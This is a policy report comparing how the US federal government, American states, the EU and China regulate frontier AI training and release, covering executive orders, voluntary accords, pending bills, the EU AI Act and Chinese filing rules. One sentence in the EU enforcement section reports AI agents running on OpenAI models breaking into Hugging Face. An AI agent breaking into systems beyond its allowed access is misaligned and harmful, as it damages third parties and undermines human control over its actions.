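Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists four commitments. Each company will monitor its models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and will assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor will also assess the monitoring, and an independent board committee will oversee both checks. The accord is voluntary and says only that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time". Trump described the approach as self-policing.

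The companies met officials again on 3 December and accepted deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to hold the first board committee meetings by the end of January. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, should report on AI's risks and opportunities around the same time.

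| Step | Legal power | Who decides | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | The president's authority over federal agencies | The NSA director decides which models are covered | No stated penalty |
| Letter to Anthropic | Export Control Reform Act | Commerce Department | Penalties under export law |
| Request about GPT-5.6 | None made public | The administration, though the responsible office is unclear | Unknown |
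| September accord | None | The companies, their auditors and their boards | No stated penalty |

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together work as a licensing system, though he concedes that no single step creates one. The administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public does. His main fear is that officials could secretly abuse this power, for example by naming one political party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the other, or by holding back one company's model while a competitor launched. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and he wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

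The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the political right, reached a similar conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. It calls the result "de facto involuntary licensing" and complains that nobody knows the requirements, not even the administration, which seemed unable to name the safeguards it would need to be comfortable with a broad release. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls this the worst version of licensing because it is arbitrary and comes after release, when customers already depend on the model.

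The administration says it has no licensing system. It says that its order rules one out, that the controls on Anthropic were a last resort against a company that would not fix a serious flaw, and that OpenAI agreed to a request. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, accepts that the order rejects an AI equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, but adds that the order also builds what a mandatory system would need most, a government test that can show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

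The text of the order lets a developer release its model if the government does not respond. But OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 from the public until the administration approved it, as a licence would require. The case of Fable 5 was closer to a product recall, because Anthropic had released the model without asking and then needed the government's consent to bring it back.

The evidence therefore supports calling this de facto release approval for two companies in June and July, but it is weaker for the months since. The framework is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers now routinely wait for consent, and the accord relies on companies to check themselves. Calling the arrangement "licensing" may also make it sound more rule-bound than it is. An ordinary licence comes with published standards, an identifiable official who decides, and a way to challenge the decision in court. OpenAI had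 none of these when it agreed to wait.

### What the controls leave alone

None of these measures requires permission to start a training run. The developer of the example model could train it without telling the federal government. It could then submit the finished model for up to 30 days of review, or decline and risk receiving a letter. If the developer kept the model for its own use, the order's pre-release review period might never begin.

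Some of the measures apply to training. A developer may ask the NSA about a model under development, and the accord's signatories have promised to monitor models during training, but neither measure lets an official refuse permission to train.

Export law could interfere with training more directly by restricting which employees can work on a model. Model weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, and the deemed-export rule applies to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Rozenshtein points out that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. If a similar letter covered a half-trained model, the developer might have to pause training or continue with only part of its team.

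### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five co-sponsors, including the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill's contents come from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

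| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | File a disclosure statement; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
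| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to move up a tier. A new company that spent $20 billion on training but had no sales would stay in the lowest tier, which requires no safety framework or audit. The Commerce Department could raise any of the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, so it could not respond if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous.

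The disclosure statement is a little like a training licence, because a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file and a paid fee. But the statement covers the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, not the model or the planned run, and the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing it. A developer that ignored the requirement would owe $10,000 a day, or $350,000 over the example run, which is a negligible part of the run's cost.

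For the largest companies, the bill would license examiners rather than models. An under secretary of commerce for AI security would approve these independent verification organisations and could revoke their licences. Each very large developer would hire one and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The organisation would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, including for models used only internally, and report to the company and the under secretary at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the organisation would then have a week to say whether that is enough.

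The bill treats precautions as adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. It defines that risk as a foreseeable, material chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological weapon attack. This test is permissive, because an examiner who expected a model to bring enormous medical benefits could accept a considerable chance of disaster. Another examiner could weigh the same evidence differently.

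The examiner would also have mixed incentives. It could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the developer would choose and presumably pay the examiner, and the bill would protect the examiner from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. The examiner could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

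### Emergency orders and the courts

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The power would apply to frontier developers of every size and could cover training runs as well as finished models. Developers would not need consent to begin.

The bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the example model would not meet this definition until about day 29 of its 35-day run. A court might well read the power more broadly, because the bill counts a company as a frontier developer once it has started training such a model. But Congress would do better to fix the definition, since the case for stopping a dangerous run is strongest early on.

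The secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, although the secretary could skip this in an emergency. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government would have to disclose the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.

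A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most. To continue the restrictions, the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings. That order would last 90 days and could be renewed with new findings. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

Until the secretary issued a final order, a developer could bring only constitutional claims. It could then ask the federal district court in Washington to set the final order aside as arbitrary or unlawful. The court would hear the case quickly, but the restrictions would stay in force unless the court suspended them. If the secretary let a provisional order expire without issuing a final one, no court would review whether the evidence had justified it.

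Forty-five days is longer than the whole example run, and much longer than the 18 days for which Anthropic's models were under control. The FRONTIER Act would have entitled Anthropic to reasons, evidence and a hearing, but the company would still have had no ordinary route to a judge before the dispute was over.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other attempt. The bill would probably prevent a repeat of the June letter if the government's stated concern were a cyberweapon. An official who gave a different reason, such as foreign military intelligence, could argue that the limit did not apply, and a court would then have to decide the real reason.

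The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and was still pending there in early September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would narrow the clause that overrides state laws and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, so Trahan's version may have better prospects in the Congress that meets in January 2027. The current bill will lapse if it has not passed by then.

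### The Secure AI Act

On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, announced the Secure AI Act (S. 5061), which would make part of the June order compulsory. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, a developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public register.

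The bill has no compute threshold. It would cover a model that performs very well, or could be modified to perform very well, on tasks that seriously threaten national security, the economy or public safety. A board based at NIST would design and revise the tests. This definition is broader than the order's, which focuses on hacking, and it could cover a small but dangerous model that the FRONTIER Act would not. It is also harder for a developer to apply before training.

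After 21 days the developer could release the model even if the NSA had found serious problems. The agency would offer guidance, but the company could ignore it. The bill does not say what happens if the tests are unfinished when the 21 days end. A developer that withheld access would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on sale without that guidance, a tenth of the minimum in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. The attorney general would first have to give the developer seven days to comply.

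The Secure AI Act would thus let the government examine a model before release but not stop it, while the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a model even if it had not tested the model itself. King & Spalding thought in July that Warner's bill was unlikely to pass before the session ended. There has been no known progress since then, and Warner would have to reintroduce the bill in the new Congress.

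## Rules for training in the European Union and China

The European Union has put into law much of what the United States now does through letters and requests. Its AI Act requires developers to tell the European Commission about their largest training runs, and lets the Commission examine the resulting models or order them off the market. China reviews AI services before they reach the public and tries to steer where companies and local governments build computing centres. Neither generally requires developers to get permission before training, although China has drafted an ethics review that would come close to requiring it for a few kinds of research.

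### The European threshold

European Commission guidance treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. If training took more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model matches or exceeds the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk. *Article 52* of the Act then requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks.

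The two weeks begin when the model passes the threshold or when the developer learns that it will. The example run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would pass 10^25 just under three days into its 35 days. If only passing the threshold counted, the notice would be due around day 17. But a developer that has reserved 100,000 chips for five weeks would almost certainly know how large its run will be. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that companies allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. Erben and colleagues proposed tying the notice to when a company commits the computing resources, before training starts. They also wanted the Commission to clarify how certain a developer has to be that its model will pass the threshold.

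A developer that thinks its model is safe despite its size can argue against the classification when it sends the notification. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using other criteria such as its abilities and number of users. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only with new evidence and after six months, which is about five times as long as the example run.

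The Commission is reviewing the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues think a threshold works best when it covers only the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The Commission would probably have to raise the current figure to achieve that, since GPT-4 already exceeded it in 2023.

### Duties and enforcement

A developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The developer must also meet the duties that apply to every general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

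*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, lists the new powers by article of the law. The AI Office, the Commission department responsible for these models, can demand documents and information (Article 91). If those don't settle the matter, it can evaluate the model itself and require access to it (Article 92). It can order the company to fix a problem or withdraw the model (Article 93), and the Commission can impose fines (Article 101). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million.

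The office first used these powers in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set of questions went to developers the Commission did not name and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. The Commission is not known to have fined a model developer under the Act.

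The EU's capacity to enforce the AI Act may be a bigger constraint than its legal powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began. In July, agents running on OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

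### Opposition in Europe

In November 2023, before the Act was passed, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for the large models that underlie other AI products, and proposed codes of conduct instead. The Act needed approval from the Council, where national governments vote and four states with more than 35% of the EU's population can block a law. The three had nearly half the population, so they needed only one more state to block it. The deal reached that December kept binding duties for models but left much of the practical detail to a voluntary code of practice.

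In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause in applying the Act. On 3 July more than 40 European executives, including the heads of Airbus, ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay. Their request covered the duties on general-purpose models and on high-risk systems, which are those for sensitive uses such as hiring. The Commission refused the next day, and the duties on models took effect on schedule in August.

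The executives had more success with the other half of their request. An amending package called the AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules by 16 months, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products by 12 months, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Omnibus did not postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models.

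On 18 July 2025 Meta announced that it would not sign the code of practice, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. It had still not signed a year later, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. X signed only the chapter on safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, as did Mistral, which had asked for the delay. Refusing to sign did not free Meta from the duties in the Act, because the code is only one way to show compliance. The Commission is not known to have penalised Meta.

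The US government has also put pressure on the EU. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate law on digital markets, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. A large fine under the AI Act would probably bring a similar response. Before August, research and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its new powers early, and one of the organisers predicted that the first three to six months would shape enforcement for years.

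### Filing and testing in China

China's main regulator of public AI services is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet. Its rules of March 2022 covered recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. Companies had to file information about such an algorithm within ten working days after launching the service. The Interim Measures of July 2023 repeated these rules' filing and security assessment requirements almost word for word for generative AI services.

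In practice the process became much stricter, according to Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, which draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. A company first completes the older filing, which is largely a formality. If the service is open to the public, the company must then make a second filing with a security self-assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also creates accounts so that provincial officials can test the model before launch. If the regulator dislikes the model's answers, the company retrains the model and tries again.

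Researchers disagree about whether to call this process registration or licensing. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, cited lawyers who had observed that many companies now only had to register their assessments with local CAC offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, found that regulators treated registration like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied. For public chatbots, Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, and the process is best described as a release approval. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024. It does not publish failures, and one lawyer said a company cannot really fail, though it can spend a long time revising its model.

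The interviews are more than two years old, and the lawyers contradicted each other on some points, including whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward documents to Beijing. The lawyers expected the tests to focus on political content, so regulators may learn little from the system about whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

The CAC continued to enforce the requirement in 2025 with a national campaign against unfiled models and other abuses. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review of that year, reports that platforms in Shanghai had taken down more than 2,700 rule-breaking AI agents by June.

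### Whether China approves training

The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research and internal use, according to the law firm Han Kun (2023). A Chinese company could therefore train the example model and use it in-house without filing anything under the Measures. No other Chinese rule is known to require approval for large training runs as such.

China's nearest equivalent to a licence for training runs is a draft on research ethics that the industry ministry and other departments published in August 2025. Under the draft, research on AI systems that merge humans and machines, steer public opinion or make highly autonomous decisions would need a second review by experts after passing an initial one. The draft has no compute threshold, so a small project could need expert review while an enormous run for another purpose would not. Training a model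 to work as an autonomous agent might fall into the last category, depending on how strictly reviewers interpret it.

The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 include a compute threshold, but it applies to exporting a model's technology, not to training the model. ChinaTalk reports that the controls would require a licence to export the core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 FLOP, and the largest had used about 2 × 10^25, twice the EU's threshold. A Chinese developer that planned to sell a model of that size in Europe would have to notify the European Commission of the training run, but would not need approval to start it in China.

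This could change. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, said in July 2026 that the government would speed up work on an AI law, according to JRJ's *国家发改委：深入实施“东数西算”工程 统筹布局、有序建设算力设施* (2026).

### The contest for computing centres

The Chinese government takes more interest in where the computing happens. Its "Eastern Data, Western Compute" project, which started a building boom in 2022, was meant to bring data centres to western regions that have cheap land and renewable power. The NDRC named eight national hubs. By March 2026 they held more than 80% of the country's AI computing capacity, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

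That figure makes the plan look more successful than it was. Irene and Nick point out in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* that only four of the eight hubs are remote. Of the other four, three surround Beijing, Shanghai and the cities of the south-east coast, and one covers two huge inland cities. Most of the new capacity was built on cheaper land near the rich eastern cities, where the customers and technicians are. The NDRC had stressed that electricity could make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But chips and construction cost far more than operating the building, and by one estimate electricity is only about 5% of the total cost over three years.

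Poorer regions built computing centres anyway. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, set aside 128 million yuan a year for subsidies, including 50 million in computing vouchers, and created a 3 billion yuan technology fund, according to a newspaper article by Lian (2026). A Reuters investigation published in Malay Mail (2025) found that state spending on computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Investors and local governments paid little attention to demand because they expected the government and state-owned firms to buy the output. Four of Reuters' sources put utilisation at around 20% to 30%. At a centre in one western city, servers filled less than half of the racks and were busy less than 30% of the time, so the centre was running at under 15% of its full capacity.

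Few of these centres could train a frontier model. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), by the government research institute CAICT, says that training a large base model takes a cluster of 10,000 or more advanced chips, while small centres suit adapting or running smaller models. Inner Mongolia's 277 exaflops of AI computing (2.77 × 10^20 operations a second) could complete the example run in under two weeks at 40% utilisation if it could all be used together. But it is spread over separate sites, and Chinese centres use a mixture of Nvidia and domestic chips that are hard to combine.

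### Beijing's response

Chinese central officials have tried to slow data-centre construction for more than two years. In its July 2024 plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the government told developers to put large new centres in the hubs first. Cities whose existing centres had filled less than half their racks were, in principle, not to plan more large ones. In 2025 the NDRC began a national review, examined projects planned after 20 March more strictly, and banned local governments from taking part in small projects. New projects would need a signed customer and a minimum rate of use. More than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in 2023. Reuters also linked the cancellations to local governments' doubts about returns.

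Local governments kept competing to build computing capacity. In May 2026 Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reported that Inner Mongolia planned to invest 731 billion yuan in computing, with projects already operating making up about 7% of the total. In July the firm's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) relayed unconfirmed rumours that Beijing had circulated limits on what local governments could build. President Xi warned against "blind competition" in October, during a visit to a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. A month later Study Times, a Communist Party newspaper, criticised localities for grabbing land and buying chips too weak for current models, according to The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026).

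Local officials are hearing both that the country needs far more computing and that they shouldn't build too much of it, so it would be unfair to treat all of this as local disobedience. Inner Mongolia is one of the official hubs, and the NDRC has cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan in new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. By June 2026, 71.4% of racks nationwide were in use, above the 60% target for the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how heavily the servers in them were used.

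Beijing is also trying to use the surplus. By March 2026 a national platform had connected about 72% of AI computing capacity so that officials could monitor it and direct work to it. According to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров*, Bloomberg reported an early plan for a 2 trillion yuan network run mostly by state telecoms companies. If that network is built, the central government would control more of the hardware for training runs and could ration access without creating a training licence.

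### Resistance by member states and by provinces

EU governments can openly and lawfully resist central rules by voting against a law, demanding amendments, or suing in the EU's courts. They can also be slow to carry out a law. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which national authority would serve as the contact point for the AI Act, a step due the previous August. But that delay mostly affects the rules that national authorities enforce on AI systems. The Commission supervises general-purpose models directly, so member states that dislike the rules for those models have to change the law or persuade the Commission to enforce it leniently.

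Provincial leaders in China have no comparable veto, and their careers depend on the party, so they have had good reason to praise the national plan while using it to justify their own projects. The central authorities can respond by blocking projects, restricting credit or removing officials. On 24 November 2026 they announced an investigation of Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, a prominent supporter of the technology industry. Chip stocks fell sharply, but the authorities didn't mention computing in the announcement, and there is no public evidence that the case concerns it.

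The Chinese provinces were also resisting limits on something they wanted. Their record is weak evidence of how they would react to an unwelcome project, and only slightly better evidence of how they would react to a training licence. They might well comply formally with a licensing rule but enforce it leniently against a local company that brought investment.

Companies in China also tend to avoid open opposition. Bit Wise suggested that some might launch abroad while waiting for approval at home, and ChinaTalk noted that the draft export rules gave developers a reason to publish large models before the rules became final. Residents' views are the least documented. The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* reports that local people praised the new roads and jobs when journalists visited a cluster of data centres in Guizhou in July 2026. It also notes that China tightly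 controls dissent, especially over central government policy, so those interviews are weak evidence that nobody objected.

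## Why American states resist central control of AI development

American states are better placed to resist than EU governments or Chinese provinces, because their laws already cover developers of frontier models and remain in force unless Congress or a court overrides them. The Trump administration and some members of Congress have tried to override state AI laws since 2025. They are not known to have overridden any state's frontier law, though the White House helped stop a frontier bill in Utah.

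### What the states would lose

Under central control, a state would lose the safety rules it has already passed and the ability to pass new ones while Congress does nothing. It would also lose influence over companies, since state laws give officials incident reports, ownership records and grounds to sue. California has the most at stake because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there.

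California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025. The Illinois legislature approved SB 315 in 2026 with nearly unanimous support, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). That bill was still awaiting the governor's decision in mid-June, but by July its federal opponents were listing it as a state statute alongside the other two.

The three laws have much in common, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, which in California means more than $500 million a year. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, protects its weights from theft and decides whether to use a model internally. When developers release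 a new frontier model, they must publish a report covering its intended uses and restrictions.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required for large developers |
| Ownership and business details filed with the state | Not required | Required for large developers | Required for large developers |
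| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

California and Illinois also require developers to give certain employees a way to report dangers anonymously.

Under all three laws, the developer of the example model could start its run at any time but would have to give the states documents and reports. The version that uses a tenth of its parameters at a time would fall below the threshold. The fines are small compared with the cost of a frontier run, so the laws probably work mainly by making companies' promises public and letting attorneys general enforce them.

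### The moratorium of 2025

The first big attempt at preemption was a clause in the 2025 budget bill that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. It exempted laws that made AI easier to deploy. Supporters later offered to shorten the pause to five years. The bill had no federal safety rules to replace the state laws.

State officials of both parties objected. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, later called the idea of a ten-year lockout "really, genuinely scary" in NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, clearly rejecting a long pause with nothing in return. The result is little evidence of how senators would vote on a narrower clause attached to real federal rules.

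### Executive Order 14365

Five months later Trump tried to restrain the states without Congress. The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025), signed on 11 December, directed the attorney general to form a task force dedicated to suing states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.

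Each of these steps depends on another source of law. The task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, or that it conflicts with an existing federal rule. The commerce argument became harder in 2023, when the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. The conflict argument is also weak against the frontier laws, because no federal statute covers frontier models.

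The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Such a standard could threaten SB 53 more directly than most of the order's other provisions. But the commission was to begin only after the Commerce Department published its list, which the department is not known to have done.

The funding threat is potentially large. The broadband programme, known as BEAD, had about $21 billion of its $42.45 billion left after officials approved every state's construction plans. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported in September that future guidance would have to name the states that could not use the remainder because of their AI laws. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said in April that guidance was a couple of months away, but it had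 still not appeared on 30 September, when six senators, including two Republicans, complained about the delay (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). New Hampshire alone was waiting for nearly $200 million. The delay affects every state, regardless of its AI laws, and leaves legislators unsure how much funding a new law might cost them.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, threatened to sue over the order, and attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia also objected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Legislators mostly carried on, introducing more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois bill, told the Associated Press "we're pretty independent" in response to the president's threat.

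### Utah and the March framework

The administration had more success with a letter opposing a bill in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a law much like California's, with the same compute threshold. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it also required child protection plans for popular chatbots. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

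The letter had no legal force. If it stopped the bill, it did so because Republican legislators did not want to oppose a Republican president. It may not work a second time. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

On 20 March the White House published a four-page framework for a national law. Under it, states could keep general laws that protect children and consumers, decide where data centres go, and choose which AI tools their agencies buy. But they "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation*. The framework also opposed penalising a developer when someone else uses its model to break the law.

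The framework would leave states in charge of many local uses of AI but remove their authority over training. It was only a recommendation to Congress, so it changed no law. Several Republican state legislators said they would keep legislating anyway. Texas state senator Angela Paxton told NPR that she liked the idea of strong federal legislation, but that states needed to be able to act until it existed. Skrmetti thought the framework was better than the moratorium, though he worried that Trump was too close to the industry.

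### Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

Colorado's 2024 AI Act addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, requiring precautions against biased decisions by AI systems in areas such as hiring and lending. Trump singled it out in his order, arguing that it might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal results for different groups. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law.

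On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and Colorado had already delayed it once, so the replacement was not clearly a victory for the litigation task force. The lawsuits may have added pressure, but they produced no precedent that the administration could use against another state.

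The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, then offered a more general legal theory. On 1 July it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about companies that secretly distort their models' answers for ideological reasons. Under the theory, consumers expect accurate answers, so a company that alters them to satisfy a state law may be deceiving its customers. If so, the state law would require something that federal law forbids, and federal law would override it. The FTC (2026) still used Colorado's AI Act as its example, although Polis had signed a law replacing it seven weeks earlier.

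Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a law firm's summary, calls this a significant new theory. Critics reject its premise. TechFreedom (2026), a technology think tank, had already argued in March that the relevant part of the FTC Act does not itself preempt any state law, and that a state's consumer rules remain valid unless they cannot coexist with the federal ones. EFF (2026), a digital rights group, added that the FTC would be judging which AI answers are accurate enough, which EFF considers a violation of free speech.

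A policy statement is an agency's reading of a law, and courts can disagree with it. This one was still a proposal in late November. Even if a court accepted the theory, it would be hard to use against SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315, because a company can publish a safety framework and report a stolen model without changing any model's answers.

### The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause

Only Congress can clearly displace the frontier laws. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have suspended for three years state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Trahan's office said the three frontier laws would be "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would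 also have overridden a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data.

Twelve days later, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the pause, warning that companies would use the pause in court to attack other state laws. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

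*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, puts the safety rules in a separate bill with a narrower preemption clause. It would bar states and localities from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases. But section 9(b), unlike the June draft, has no expiry date. That should worry Fiefia more than the earlier limit, of which he said, "Three years is a lifetime in AI," in Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

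The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the laws of California, New York and Illinois. The wording is less clear, because "new" could mean any obligation beyond those in the federal act, or only obligations that a state adds after the act passes. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" the obligations, which supports the broader reading, but California would argue for the narrower one.

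The clause also restricts states in at least one area that the federal duties do not fully cover. No state could require a developer to report a safety incident involving an AI model, frontier or not, but the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. If thieves stole the weights of the smaller version of the example model, trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, the federal act would not require the developer to report the theft, and a state could not pass an AI law requiring it. A general law on data breaches might still apply.

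States would keep a supporting role in enforcement. A state attorney general who opted in could receive reports and sue for penalties under the federal act. But if the U.S. attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would stop, and it could resume only if the federal case ended without settling the matter. This arrangement would do little to reassure a state that distrusts the federal administration.

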